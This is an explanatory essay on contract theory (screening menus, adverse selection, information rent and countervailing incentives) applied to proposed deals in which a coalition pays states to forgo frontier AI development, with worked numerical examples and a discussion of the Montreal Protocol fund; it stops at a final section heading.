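# Screening menus and adverse selection in offers to pay states for AI restraint

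## What problem does hidden information create when states are paid to forgo frontier AI?

Payment for AI restraint is a deal in which a government or coalition pays another state to limit or give up developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The payment could be money, computer chips, access to AI models or a promise of protection. No such deal is in force, but several researchers and policy groups have proposed versions of one.

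The government or coalition making the offer (the offering side) must set a payment without knowing what the other state's AI programme is worth to that state, and the state has reasons not to tell the truth. A state with a weak programme can exaggerate its strength to get a larger payment, while a state with a strong one may prefer to conceal it. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties who know different things, has addressed similar problems since the 1970s, mostly for insurers and regulated firms.

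### Who has proposed paying, and with what

The usual model for paying states to forgo frontier AI is nuclear policy. In his "Atoms for Peace" address of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an AI counterpart in which the United States and its allies would regulate AI at home, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share benefits with members to offset the burden of regulation.

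The fullest catalogue of possible benefits comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort them by where they arise in the making of AI:

- the resources for building AI systems, such as computing power, data, trained people and know-how
- access to finished systems, through applications or paid interfaces
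- a share of the proceeds, from company profits or tax revenue

One proposal is to make access to AI conditional on joining international AI agreements. Another is that leading states could promise part of their windfall to states behind the frontier, giving those states less reason to run risky programmes of their own. These proposals come with the caveat that the main commercial chatbots are already available in most countries, so ordinary access is a weak inducement. Another caveat is that sharing AI technology can narrow the gap between a leader and a laggard, which might tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Chips are riskier than cash in this respect, because they directly strengthen the programme that the offering side wants to hold back.

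The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the coalition would encourage other states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that was not enough, it would use sanctions and visa bans. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also combines redistribution and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly so that other countries would feel less need for their own frontier computing power. This approach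 aims to encourage restraint without a formal agreement.

Other proposals rely on what a state would lose by staying out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would restrict exports of the most advanced chips to states outside it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes trade as a further incentive to sign.

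As of late 2026 no government has publicly agreed to pay another to forgo frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues cite two looser arrangements, a US partnership that pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries and a Chinese initiative that promises help with AI infrastructure. They treat both as ways of winning partners, and as they describe them, neither requires the recipient to give up a frontier programme. In June 2026 the G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced US models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, but the purpose was cyber defence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty is missing. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, but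 they call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

### What outsiders can see of a national AI programme

The side making the offer would already have some information about a state's AI capacity, because large data centres are hard to hide and analysts have become good at studying them from overhead images. For example, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

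The estimate started from the cooling equipment visible in commercial satellite images, since the heat a building can shed limits the power its computers can draw. This gave 286 megawatts for four densely cooled buildings. Blurred, coloured fans in one image suggested that the cooling was running. Estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with an assumed four-month delay between sale and installation, then indicated which chips probably filled the racks. This gave about 113,000 chips in operation, equal in performance to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a common unit. The site has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

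This is impressive detective work, but the 90% range still runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, an almost fourfold spread for one site that specialists have studied closely. Some inputs did not come from the pictures. Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* (2026) scales the capacity down by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, which pictures of the roof cannot show.

National totals are harder to estimate. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts for data centres of every kind. Knowing the number of chips would also not show how they are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like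 the identity checks that banks run on their customers.

### What they cannot see

Better training methods can get more capability out of the same chips, and satellite images can't detect them. Companies also hold back their strongest systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of AI firms that might agree to slow down together, assumes that internal capabilities become observable only after a lag. In that model, a longer lag makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The lag would also be a problem before any agreement exists, because whoever is making the offer would have to price a programme using public models that lag behind its current capabilities. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that US models are around seven months ahead of China's, and a few months of unseen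 progress would be large relative to that gap.

A state may also have projects that nobody outside knows about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run undetectable AI projects. It suggests that tracking the location of all AI chips would make a secret data centre much less likely. Inspectors might later uncover some hidden projects, but the first offer is made before they arrive.

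How much a state's leaders value their AI programme is the hardest thing to observe. Two governments with identical chips and models could demand very different prices for giving them up. One might think advanced AI so dangerous that it would stop for a token sum, while the other might expect AI to decide its economic future or its survival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* allows for signatories holding stronger or weaker beliefs about both the risks and the benefits of AI development. Asking the leaders does not help much, because if the payment depends on their answer, a government that would stop for very little has an incentive to describe its programme as vital.

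### Type, reservation value and adverse selection

In contract theory, a state's type is what it knows about itself that the side making the offer does not. Here, that is mainly its AI capability and the value of its programme. Real states vary in many ways, but two types are enough to show the main difficulty. A capable state has a serious frontier programme and loses a good deal with each step of restraint. A weak state has little to give up, so it loses less from the same step.

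The reservation value is what a state expects to get if it refuses the offer, and so the least it will accept. For an AI programme, this depends on how the state thinks a world without the deal would go. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a simple model of two rivals deciding whether to enter a treaty. Staying out is more attractive to a state if it is more likely to win the race or would gain more by winning, and less attractive if the race is more likely to end in catastrophe. With values described in the paper as plausible, even a state with an 80% chance of winning could prefer the treaty. If the leader would still refuse, the laggard could offer concessions to increase the leader's payoff from cooperating.

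The penalties in some of the proposals above lower this reservation value. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state that refused would lose access to the best foreign chips, so it would accept a smaller payment for its consent. The effect would presumably be smaller for a state that makes its own chips, and again the state knows better than anyone else how much smaller.

Because types are hidden, an offer attracts the wrong states or pays some of them too much. This problem is called adverse selection, and it is easy to confuse with cheating. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) distinguishes adverse selection from moral hazard by what is hidden. In adverse selection, one party has private information about itself before it decides whether to sign, such as how costly certain actions would be for it. In moral hazard, one party cannot observe what the other does after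 signing. A government that exaggerates its programme during negotiations is exploiting hidden information, while one that takes the money and then secretly trains a forbidden model is exploiting hidden action.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Inspectors who caught every breach would ensure that the offering side got the restraint it paid for, but it could still have paid ten times too much. The two problems overlap in practice, because a secret data centre that is part of a state's type before it signs becomes a violation once it has signed.

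### Why one price for everyone fails

Suppose the payer offers every state the same amount for a fixed level of restraint, such as doing no training runs above a certain size.

If the payment is high enough to satisfy a capable state, weak states will sign too. They collect the full amount for giving up training runs they were unlikely to attempt, and the offering side spends much of its budget on restraint it would have had anyway. If the payment is low, weak states still sign, because even a small sum exceeds what they lose, but the capable state declines because the offer is below its reservation value. The agreement may then have many members while the programme that prompted it continues outside the agreement.

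A compromise payment does not help, because a capable state will reject any payment below its reservation value, and any payment above that value overpays weak states. Which mistake is more tolerable depends on how likely a state is to be capable and how much its restraint is worth.

For frontier AI, losing the capable state looks like the worse mistake. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest actor to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Most of the delay therefore comes from stopping a few programmes, although restraining weaker states becomes more valuable once the leaders have stopped.

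Public evidence lets the offering side set a separate price for each state to some degree. A country without a single large data centre is easy to distinguish from China, and Dennis and colleagues counted only the United States and China as the main frontier states in early 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also pursuing the frontier. Hidden information remains a problem because states that look alike from outside can still differ in their algorithms, their secret projects and their leaders' priorities, and any one of these could change the right price substantially.

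### The menu as a remedy

Insurers have long faced the same problem. A car insurer cannot tell careful drivers from reckless ones by asking, since both will say they are careful. So it offers everyone a choice between an expensive policy that covers almost every loss and a cheap one with a large deductible, the part of each claim that drivers pay themselves. Reckless drivers expect to pay the deductible often, so they tend to choose the expensive policy, while careful drivers take the cheap one. The insurer therefore learns something about how risky drivers are from the policies they choose.

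The deductible must be large enough to deter the reckless driver, so the careful driver gets less cover than he or she would have liked to buy at a fair price.

A set of packages like this, open to all, is called a menu, and screening means designing the menu so that different types pick different packages. With AI, the offering side would publish several packages that differ in the payment, in how much frontier activity the state gives up, and in how much inspection it accepts. If the terms are right, a weak state does better by taking the modest package meant for it than by posing as capable.

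No published model appears to apply screening to payments for AI restraint. The treaty-entry model described above comes near because it allows concessions from one state to another, but it has no menu and takes the chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe as given. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes hidden types, since a state that is ahead in AI knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate a rival's sovereignty and the rival does not. But there the informed state moves first and tries to show what type it is, which economists call signalling. In screening, the uninformed side moves first by writing the menu. The results that bear on such a menu come from work on regulated firms, pollution treaties and crisis bargaining, and each has to be checked before it is applied to AI.

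## How can a menu of offers make a state reveal what restraint would cost it?

Economists worked out how to write screening menus for tax authorities, regulators and sellers.

### Where the method comes from

A government that sets an income tax can see what people earn but not what they could have earned. If it taxes high earners heavily, a talented person can work less and pass for a less talented one. William Vickrey put this problem into mathematical form in 1945 but could not fully solve it, and James Mirrlees did so in 1971. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1996), which gave the two men that year's economics prize, credits Mirrlees with finding the condition that makes the problem manageable, which economists call single crossing. Applied to restraint, it requires that a state with a lower total cost also have a lower cost for each further step of restraint.

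Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied the approach to a monopoly whose costs the regulator cannot see. The firm reports its cost, and the regulator sets the price and the subsidy by a rule fixed in advance. A low-cost firm would like to report high costs and collect more money, so the rule makes a high report less attractive by letting a firm that gives one sell less. Two years later, Eric Maskin and John Riley solved the reverse problem, in which a seller does not know how much each buyer wants the product. The seller publishes a list of quantities and total prices without asking buyers to report anything, and the keenest buyers pick the largest quantities.

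Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added hidden effort to Baron and Myerson's model in 1986. Baron and Myerson had taken the firm's costs as given, which leaves out the cost overruns that trouble many regulated industries, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) notes. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator sees the firm's final costs but can't tell whether high costs come from poor technology or slack management. The menu therefore has to separate firms by their technology and give them a reason to keep costs down.

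The Baron and Myerson model seems to fit AI restraint better than Laffont and Tirole's, in which the regulator can base payments on the firm's accounts. Most of what a state loses by forgoing frontier AI is an advantage it never gains, which auditors can't measure from accounts.

### The running example

*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) reduces this family of models to one buyer and one producer with two possible costs. The model also describes payments for AI restraint if the producer is a state and the product is the frontier activity it gives up.

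Let q be the number of units of restraint a state supplies, where a unit is something both weak and capable states can supply, such as agreeing not to build a large data centre. The offering side values q units at 10q − q²/2, measured in the same money as its payments. The value of one more unit starts near 10 and falls steadily, to 10 − q once the state has supplied q. Restraint costs a weak state 2 per unit and a capable state 4. Each type has probability one half, which can be either the offering side's belief about a single state or the actual share of each type in a large group. Refusing is worth zero to both types, so each will accept any payment that covers its costs.

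If the offering side knew which type it faced, it would keep buying until one more unit was worth what it cost. It would buy 8 units from a weak state, where one more unit is worth 10 − 8 = 2, the same as its cost. It would pay 16 for units worth 48, a gain of 32. It would buy 6 units from a capable state, paying 24 for units worth 42, a gain of 18. Both types are equally likely, so the expected gain is 25.

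The weak state promises more restraint than the capable one. This follows from assuming that a unit of restraint is worth the same whichever state supplies it, an assumption that fits pollution better than AI.

If the offering side cannot tell the types apart and offers both packages, a weak state will not choose the one meant for it. That package pays it 16 for restraint that costs it 16, while the other pays 24 for 6 units that cost it only 12. Both types therefore choose 6 units for 24, and the offering side's expected gain drops to 18. This is also the most it can get from any single package that both types accept, because the payment must cover the capable state's cost of 4 per unit whichever type accepts.

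### Why two packages are enough

In this model, a well-designed menu with one package per type serves the offering side at least as well as any more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of talks, a questionnaire or sealed bids. This follows from a result called the revelation principle.

Any procedure, however complicated, can be replaced by a menu that produces the same results. In the original procedure, a weak state works out its best strategy and ends with a certain amount of restraint and a certain payment. A capable state does the same and ends with its own pair. The offering side could instead publish these two pairs as a menu. A weak state would not prefer the capable state's pair, because it could already have had that pair by behaving in the original procedure as a capable state does, and it chose otherwise. The same reasoning applies to the capable state, so each type picks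 its own pair from the menu.

Allan Gibbard proved an early version of the revelation principle in 1973 while studying voting rules. Several economists, including Roger Myerson, extended it over the next six years, and according to Laffont and Martimort the name first appeared in Baron and Myerson's paper. The best menu that induces each type to choose honestly does at least as well as any other negotiating procedure, so there is no need to search through them all.

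The principle covers only claims that either type of state could make, so evidence that a weak state could not fake needs separate treatment. It also assumes that the offering side can bind itself not to use later what it learns from the choice. Laffont and Martimort further assume that the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a court enforces the contract, but no court has that power over governments. Even when these assumptions hold, the offering side still has to pay to get honest answers.

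### Which constraints bind

Write the weak state's package as q₁ units for a payment of t₁, and the capable state's as q₂ units for t₂. A workable menu has to satisfy four conditions:

- the weak state is willing to sign: t₁ − 2q₁ ≥ 0
- the capable state is willing to sign: t₂ − 4q₂ ≥ 0
- the weak state does not prefer the other package: t₁ − 2q₁ ≥ t₂ − 2q₂
- the capable state does not prefer the other package: t₂ − 4q₂ ≥ t₁ − 4q₁

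The first pair are participation constraints and the second pair are incentive constraints. Adding the two incentive constraints cancels the payments and leaves q₁ ≥ q₂. So no menu can get more restraint from the capable state than from the weak one, even if the offering side would prefer that.

Only two of the four conditions "bind", meaning that they actually limit the offering side. The weak state's willingness to sign does not bind, because the weak state can always take the capable state's package and supply the same restraint for 2 less per unit. A package that covers the capable state's costs therefore more than covers the weak state's. The condition that the capable state must not gain by posing as weak does not bind either, because posing would require it to supply more restraint at a price set for a state with lower costs.

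That leaves the capable state's participation constraint and the weak state's incentive constraint. Both hold with equality at the best menu. If the capable state received more than its costs, the offering side could cut both payments by the same small amount without changing either state's choice. If the weak state strictly preferred its own package, the offering side could cut the weak state's payment alone.

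The two equalities fix the payments. The capable state receives 4q₂, exactly what its restraint costs. The weak state receives its own cost plus what it could have earned by posing as capable:

weak state's information rent = (4 − 2) × q₂ = 2q₂

In general, the rent is the difference in cost per unit of restraint multiplied by the restraint asked of the capable, high-cost state. It does not depend on the weak state's own restraint, so the offering side can lower the rent only by asking less of the capable state.

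Here the weak state collects the rent, because it gives up little by accepting restraint and refusing is worth the same to both types. Laffont and Martimort call that second assumption debatable, and when capable states have much more to gain by refusing, they can collect the rent instead.

### The best menu

Suppose the offering side keeps the restraint levels it would choose with full information, 8 and 6. The weak state's rent is then 12, so it must receive 28 for its 8 units. The expected gain is 19, slightly more than the single package yields.

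The offering side can improve on this by shrinking the capable state's package. Going from 6 units to 5 reduces the net value of a deal with a capable state by only 0.5, from 18 to 17.5, because the sixth unit was worth barely more than it cost. It also reduces the weak state's rent by 2. Because the two types are equally likely, the offering side gains from this change. Going from 5 units to 4 reduces the net value by 1.5 and the rent by another 2. Going from 4 to 3 would reduce the net value by 2.5 and the rent by only 2, so the offering side should stop at 4.

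The best menu is therefore 8 units of restraint for 24 coins or 4 units for 16. A weak state nets 8 coins from either package and, by assumption, takes the 8-unit package intended for it. Adding one coin to that package would make the weak state prefer it. A capable state breaks even on the 4-unit package and would lose 8 coins on the larger one.

| Offer | Weak state supplies | Capable state supplies | Expected gain |
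|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 8 for 16 | 6 for 24 | 25 |
| Best menu | 8 for 24 | 4 for 16 | 20 |
| Menu with full-information restraint | 8 for 28 | 6 for 24 | 19 |
| One package for all | 6 for 24 | 6 for 24 | 18 |
| Package for weak states only | 8 for 16 | nothing | 16 |

The offering side loses 5 compared with full information. An expected 4 of that is rent, because half of the time it pays a weak state 8 more than the state's costs. The other 1 is from restraint forgone, because half of the time it deals with a capable state, and that deal yields 16 instead of 18.

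The weak state's package can stay at the efficient 8 units because no other type wants to pose as weak. Cutting it would lose valuable restraint without reducing the rent. The offering side deliberately makes only the capable state's package worse, because another type wants that one. The car insurer's large deductible serves the same purpose.

The offering side gains only 2 more from the menu than from the single package. It now knows which type of state it has signed, but learning this was expensive, and it still gets much less than the 25 it could have had.

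Whether the rent is a loss depends on whose welfare counts. The offering side in the example counts all the money it hands over as a loss. Baron and Myerson's regulator instead gives some weight to the firm's profit, though less than to the consumers' benefit. If the offering side counted half of the other state's net benefit as its own, it would ask the capable state for 5 units instead of 4, and if it counted all of it, it would go back to 6. This could matter for proposals that combine restraint with sharing the benefits of AI, since getting money to poorer states is part of their purpose. Laffont and Tirole give both sides equal weight and still find that rents are costly, because the government has to raise the money through taxes that do damage elsewhere in the economy.

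### When to leave capable states out

The case for shrinking the capable state's package gets stronger as weak states become more likely. The offering side then pays the rent more often and has fewer occasions to benefit from the capable state's restraint. If p is the probability that the state is weak, the best level of restraint for the capable state is

q₂ = 6 − 2p/(1 − p)

This gives the 4 units of the example at p = 1/2, 2 units at p = 2/3, and none at p = 3/4. When p is 3/4 or higher, the offering side does best to publish only the package of 8 units for 16. Capable states turn that package down, so the offering side pays no rent but gets no restraint from them.

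Outside information affects the menu by changing p. Suppose satellite pictures make the offering side more confident, but not certain, that a state is weak. In this model, it should then offer a worse package for the case where the state is capable. If the state is in fact capable, the deal will restrain it less than one designed without the pictures would have.

A fixed cost of taking part gives the buyer more reason to leave capable states out. Suppose that every government wants a lump sum just for signing, perhaps because joining is unpopular at home. In the example with equal odds, the buyer does better by leaving out the capable state once that sum exceeds 8. Laffont and Martimort show that if there is no such sum and the first units of restraint are valuable enough, the buyer should always offer some deal to the high-cost type.

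A regulator may accept shutting out the high-cost firm to keep subsidies down, but with AI restraint, losing the capable state is probably a worse mistake than overpaying. The calculation allows that loss only because it gives every unit of restraint the same value.

### When the menu shrinks to one offer

Scher and colleagues' estimates of catch-up times suggest that a unit of restraint from a state at the frontier is probably worth much more than one from a state far behind. Valuing the capable state's restraint more highly makes the offering side more eager to include that state, but it also makes screening harder.

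Suppose each unit of restraint from the capable state is worth a more than before. With full information, the offering side would buy 6 + a units from it. The usual cut reduces this to 4 + a in the best menu. But no menu can get more restraint from the capable state than from the weak one, which supplies 8 units. Once a is greater than 4, the offering side wants more than 8 units from the capable state, which the incentive constraints rule out.

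It then has to give up on separating the types. If a is 6, for example, its best offer is a single package of 9 units for 36. The weak state also takes it and earns 18 more than its costs. Laffont and Martimort describe the general case, which Roger Guesnerie and Laffont named non-responsiveness. The buyer most wants the product from the seller who finds it most expensive to supply, so the buyer cannot use what the seller knows.

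This looks like a serious problem for AI restraint. The states whose restraint costs them most are plausibly the ones whose restraint is worth most to everyone else, and the simple menu works only if the gap in value between states is not much larger than the gap in cost.

A complete halt causes a similar problem. If every signatory must give up all frontier training, the packages cannot differ in how much restraint they require. If they differed only in payment, every state would take the largest one, so the offering side is left with a single price, which must be high enough for the capable state to accept. To separate types under a halt, it would need to vary another term that burdens them differently, such as the halt's start date or the inspections a state must accept.

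The designer of a menu may be unable to vary payments. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) studies the regulator in Baron and Myerson's model when subsidies are impossible. Under certain conditions, the best policy is then a simple cap on the firm's price, and sometimes the best cap is low enough that high-cost firms drop out. A coalition that could offer only one indivisible benefit, such as membership of a security pact, would also have no payment to vary.

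### Many types instead of two

The theory extends to any number of types spread over a range of costs, and most of the research literature uses this version. Let θ (theta) be a state's cost per unit of restraint. Let F(θ) be the probability that a state's cost is θ or lower, and f(θ) the density at θ, which measures how common costs very close to θ are. With full information, the offering side would buy restraint from each type until one more unit was worth θ. With hidden types it should stop when one more unit is worth

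θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

The added term reflects the extra rent that the offering side must pay to keep states from overstating their costs. Suppose it asks each state with cost θ for one more unit of restraint. It gains restraint only from those states, and f(θ) measures how many there are. But their package is now more tempting to every state with a lower cost, so the offering side has to raise the rent of all those states, and F(θ) measures how many there are. Dividing F(θ) by f(θ) gives the additional rent per unit of restraint gained. The offering side should therefore act as if the state's cost were higher than it is, by an amount that depends on how many lower-cost states could imitate it.

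For the state with the lowest cost, F is zero, so its package stays efficient. Every other state supplies less restraint than it would if the payer knew its cost. All states earn some rent except the one with the highest cost.

If costs are spread evenly between 2 and 4, F(θ)/f(θ) is θ − 2. The lowest-cost type supplies 8 units and the highest-cost type supplies 4, as in the two-type menu, while a state with a cost of 3 supplies 6 units instead of the 7 it would supply under full information. The offering side's expected gain is about 18.7, compared with 18 from the single package of 6 units for 24 and about 24.7 under full information. The continuous menu therefore improves on the single package by less than the two-package menu did.

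In practice, the offering side would not have to ask states to report their costs. Laffont and Martimort show that it can turn such a menu into a published tariff and let each state choose how much restraint to sell, much as Maskin and Riley's seller does with its customers. In this example, the tariff pays 16 for the first 4 units, and then the price of each further unit falls gradually from 4 to 2. Each state stops selling where the price has fallen to its own cost, so the amount it sells reveals that cost.

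The formula requires the adjusted cost to rise steadily with θ, which it does for most common single-peaked distributions. Where it doesn't, the best menu gives a band of neighbouring types the same package. A larger worry is that the side making the offer has to know F. A regulator may have seen dozens of water companies, but nobody has a comparable sample of states that have sold their frontier AI programmes.

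### A treaty as a screening contract

Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, made an early attempt to apply this theory to a treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had negotiated it largely among themselves, and then realised that their cuts would achieve little if developing countries produced more of these chemicals as they grew. At a conference in London in 1990, many developing countries accepted controls with a ten-year delay. In return, a Multilateral Fund would cover their "incremental costs", such as new equipment and retraining. The rich countries did not know how large those costs were, and often the developing countries did not know either.

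In Kerr's model, the rich countries act together as a "core" that offers a contract to one poorer "non-core" country. Everyone knows the range in which the poorer country's cost per unit of protection lies. If that country already knows its own cost when the core makes the offer, the standard result follows, including the F/f term. A low-cost country earns a surplus, while a high-cost country earns none and protects the ozone layer less than would be efficient, because the core makes the high-cost package less attractive to low-cost countries that might pretend to have high costs.

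The outcome improves if the two sides sign before the state learns its cost, because the offering side can then charge an entry fee. In the running example, it could charge 6 and promise the state a later choice between 8 units for 28 and 6 units for 24. The state will end up 6 ahead if it turns out to be weak and 6 behind if it turns out to be capable, so it breaks even on average and is willing to sign. Both types then choose their full-information level of restraint. The offering side nets 19 on average from the menu and collects 6 from the fee, which brings it back to 25.

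The fee recovers the rent before anyone knows which type of state will earn it. Once the state has paid, it has no reason to leave at the second stage, since even the capable type covers its costs from then on. This depends on the state being risk-neutral. Laffont and Martimort find that a risk-averse party has to be compensated for the uncertainty, and that the cut in the high-cost type's package then returns, but is smaller.

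Kerr concluded that climate negotiators should settle terms early, while countries were still about equally ignorant. This argument might partly apply to AI. Governments know roughly what their programmes can do today, but few can know what those programmes will be worth in five years, and they could sign a deal about later restraint before they find out. However, today's differences in capability are already private information, and an entry fee can't change that.

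Kerr also doubted that anyone could collect such a fee. A treaty that has poor countries pay rich ones in advance for uncertain payments later would be hard to defend politically. In the Montreal case, Kerr looked for the fee in other things developing countries gave up by signing, such as data on their use of the chemicals and a public promise to meet the later targets, though it was unclear how firmly anyone would hold them to that promise. If the fee is too small, the core goes back to cutting the high-cost country's package.

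The early record of the Fund fits the model only loosely. Officially, the Fund paid only costs, which would leave no rent. Kerr thought that countries with cheap projects probably received a surplus, because the Fund could not observe true costs, and that this may have encouraged them to propose more and larger projects. But most of the projects in the first three years involved large countries or firms with some foreign ownership. Kerr could not say whether those were the cheapest places to cut, and suspected that bargaining power partly decided where the money went. China and India had fought hard over the terms before agreeing to sign.

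For such cases, Kerr advised paying powerful countries a lump sum at the start without changing the price per unit of protection. Special rates distort how much protection each country provides, whereas a signing payment only affects how the gains are divided. For AI, that would mean paying a strong state to sign separately from paying it for restraint. This works best before types are known, since a state that can pose as strong will also ask for the signing payment.

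Two of Kerr's simplifications matter more for AI than they did for ozone. Ozone-depleting chemicals mix evenly in the atmosphere, so it made no difference which country cut its emissions, but it matters a great deal which state stops training frontier models. Kerr also modelled a single deal, and warned that countries expecting to renegotiate would have a reason to hide their costs.

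## Which states earn the information rent, capable ones or weak ones?

In the running example, the weak state earns the rent because restraint costs it less. If the offering side bought something that capable states supply more cheaply, those states would earn the rent.

### Buying something that capable states supply cheaply

Suppose the offering side pays states to convert computing power to civilian use, for instance by turning AI training clusters over to hospitals and weather forecasters. The work takes engineers and experience with large clusters, and a capable state has more of both. Suppose, then, that a unit of conversion costs a capable state 2 and a weak state 4, with everything else unchanged.

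The best menu is again 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16. The capable state now takes the larger package and earns a surplus of 8, while the weak state takes the smaller one and breaks even. The offering side now has to guard against a capable state understating its ability to convert, rather than a weak state exaggerating its programme to sell restraint. The capable state might claim a shortage of engineers, for example, because the 4-unit package pays 4 per unit for work that costs it only 2.

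Understatement is probably harder to disprove than overstatement. The side making the offer can ask a state that claims a large programme to show it, but a state can hardly prove that it has no more engineers than it admits to.

Many real packages would combine restraint with conversion, since a state that converts a training cluster also loses the models it would have trained there. Suppose the lost models cost a weak state 2 per unit and a capable state 4, as before, while the conversion work adds 3 for the weak state and 1 for the capable one. Both types then have a cost of 5 per unit. Neither gains by posing as the other, and a single package does as well as full information would. Adding conversion makes each unit more expensive, so it only makes sense if the conversion is worth having for its own sake. But an offering side with some choice over what it buys also has some control over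 who earns the rent.

### When refusing is worth more to one type

Reservation values can also differ between types. Rent is only what a state gets beyond what it could have had by refusing. If a capable state had much more to gain by refusing, it would get a larger payment, but the increase would not be rent because it would only match what the state gave up.

In the restraint example, the larger payment to the capable state increases the weak state's rent. If refusing is worth 3 to the capable state and zero to the weak one, the offering side has to pay 19 instead of 16 for the capable state's 4 units. A weak state could gain 11 by taking that package, so the offering side has to pay it 27 instead of 24 for its own 8 units. Once refusing is worth more than 4 to the capable state, the offering side does better to deal only with weak states.

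This affects the value of penalties such as a ban on chip exports to states that stay out. A ban that hurts only weak states saves the offering side nothing here, because those states already receive more than the minimum they would accept. A penalty that lowered the capable state's payoff from staying out by 3 would let the offering side cut both payments by 3. But the states with the strongest programmes are also the most likely to make their own chips.

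The two differences work against each other if the type with more to gain by refusing is also the cheaper supplier. This could happen with conversion, where a capable state does the work for less but may also have more to gain by staying outside the agreement. If it poses as weak, it can claim a higher cost per unit, but it also implies that it would gain little by refusing and would sign for less. Economists call these opposing temptations countervailing incentives.

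According to Martimort and Stole, the first study of contracts of this kind was Lewis and Sappington's *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (1989). The paper is about a regulated firm whose fixed costs are lower when its unit cost is higher. A firm with a low unit cost is tempted to overstate it, while a firm with a high unit cost is tempted to understate it and claim larger fixed costs.

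The table below shows the best menu for conversion as the value of refusing rises for the capable state and stays at zero for the weak one. The last column is the difference between the offering side's expected gain and what it would gain if it knew the state's type.

| Value of refusing to the capable state | Capable state's package | Weak state's package | Rent | Loss from hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
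| 0 | 8 for 24 | 4 for 16 | 8 to the capable state | 5 |
| 4 | 8 for 24 | 4 for 16 | 4 to the capable state | 3 |
| 10 | 8 for 26 | 5 for 20 | none | 0.25 |
| 14 | 8 for 30 | 6 for 24 | none | 0 |
| 18 | 9 for 36 | 6 for 24 | none | 0.25 |
| 24 | 10 for 44 | 6 for 28 | 4 to the weak state | 3 |

When refusing is worth less than 12 to the capable state, that state wants to pose as weak. Between 12 and 16, neither type gains by posing, and the offering side does as well as if it knew each state's type. Above 16, the payment to the capable state is so large that the weak state wants to claim it. The offering side then asks the capable state for more than the efficient 8 units, since the extra units are especially hard for a weak state to supply. Above 20, the extra units are no longer enough to deter the weak state, and it earns a rent.

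With many types, countervailing incentives can produce a menu that offers different types the same package. Suppose conversion costs are spread evenly between 2 and 4 per unit, and the value of refusing falls linearly with cost, from 14 for the lowest-cost supplier to zero for the highest-cost one. For every type, the cost of 7 units plus the value of refusing is then 28, so a package of 7 units for 28 leaves each type exactly as well off as if it had refused.

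The best menu gives that package to the half of states with costs between 2.5 and 3.5. States with lower costs supply up to 8 units, and those with higher costs supply as few as 6. The offering side expects to gain 17.58, compared with 17.67 under full information. Offering every state 7 units for 28 would still gain it 17.5. A single price is therefore almost as good as a menu here, although it works badly for plain restraint.

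The numbers in this example were chosen to balance, and real reservation values could follow a different pattern. *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) classifies the possibilities by how the reservation value changes with type. In Lewis and Sappington's model, one type in the middle earns no rent, and neighbouring types get the same package. If the reservation value instead rises very steeply towards the low-cost end, types in the middle earn the most rent and those at both extremes earn none.

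Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995), in *On Countervailing Incentives*, had already shown that this curvature determines whether the best contract separates all the types or may pool some of them. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, found that the buyer may do best to leave out types in the middle. A coalition buying conversion could therefore attract the strongest and weakest states while those in between stayed out.

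### A polluter with two possible lies

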